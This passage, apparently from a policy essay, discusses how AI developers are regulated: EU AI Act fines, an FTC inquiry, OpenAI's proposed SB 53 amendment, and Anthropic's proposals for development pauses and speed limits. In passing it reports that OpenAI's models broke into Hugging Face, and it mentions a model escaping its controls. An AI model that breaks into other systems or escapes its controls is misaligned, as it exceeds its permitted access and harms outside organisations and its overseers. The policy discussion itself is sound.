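The European penalty is far larger. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, more than the cost of the six-week delay. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, which is less specific than the code of practice. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is formally voluntary. Companies such as OpenAI have signed it because following it is a way to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that departs from the code therefore loses a convenient defence, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the law.

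In the United States, a developer may also face legal trouble for misleading its customers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry is still open. A drawback of its legal basis is that a precise promise is easier to prove false than a vague one. If the commission punished developers only for breaking clear promises, they would have another reason to write "may" instead of "will".

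### Developers who ask for stricter laws

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the gap the company had noticed. No disclosure rule applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and the public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

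OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A model that escaped its controls but stayed on the developer's own computers would apparently not count. Still, the amendment would cover the kind of accident that had just embarrassed OpenAI, and would bind the company even if it later preferred to keep quiet.

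Amodei has asked for much more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for compulsory testing for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control. In his November essay, he asks for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the most advanced models, in addition to the risk assessments and outside checks already described.

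He considered two methods for the last of these, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). One is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The other, which he prefers because it rewards whoever builds safeguards fastest, is to stop companies from training or deploying a new model until its safeguards are ready. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was needed.

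This would fix the main fault in the clauses about rivals, since the developer would no longer decide for itself whether a clause had been triggered. It would work as Rogoff intended only if the centre were stricter than the companies and independent enough to stay that way. A president who wanted faster progress could appoint someone lenient. Congress would also have to give the centre access to unreleased models, or the centre would have to rely on the developers' own accounts.

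Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal speed limit on AI development would also slow a company's American rivals. Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but The Straits Times notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, waiting 60 to 90 days would set the company back by 30 to 45 days, or a third to a half of a three-month lead. A law would set its American rivals back by the same amount, so its lead over them would hardly change. Its lead over Chinese developers would still shrink because they would not have to wait.
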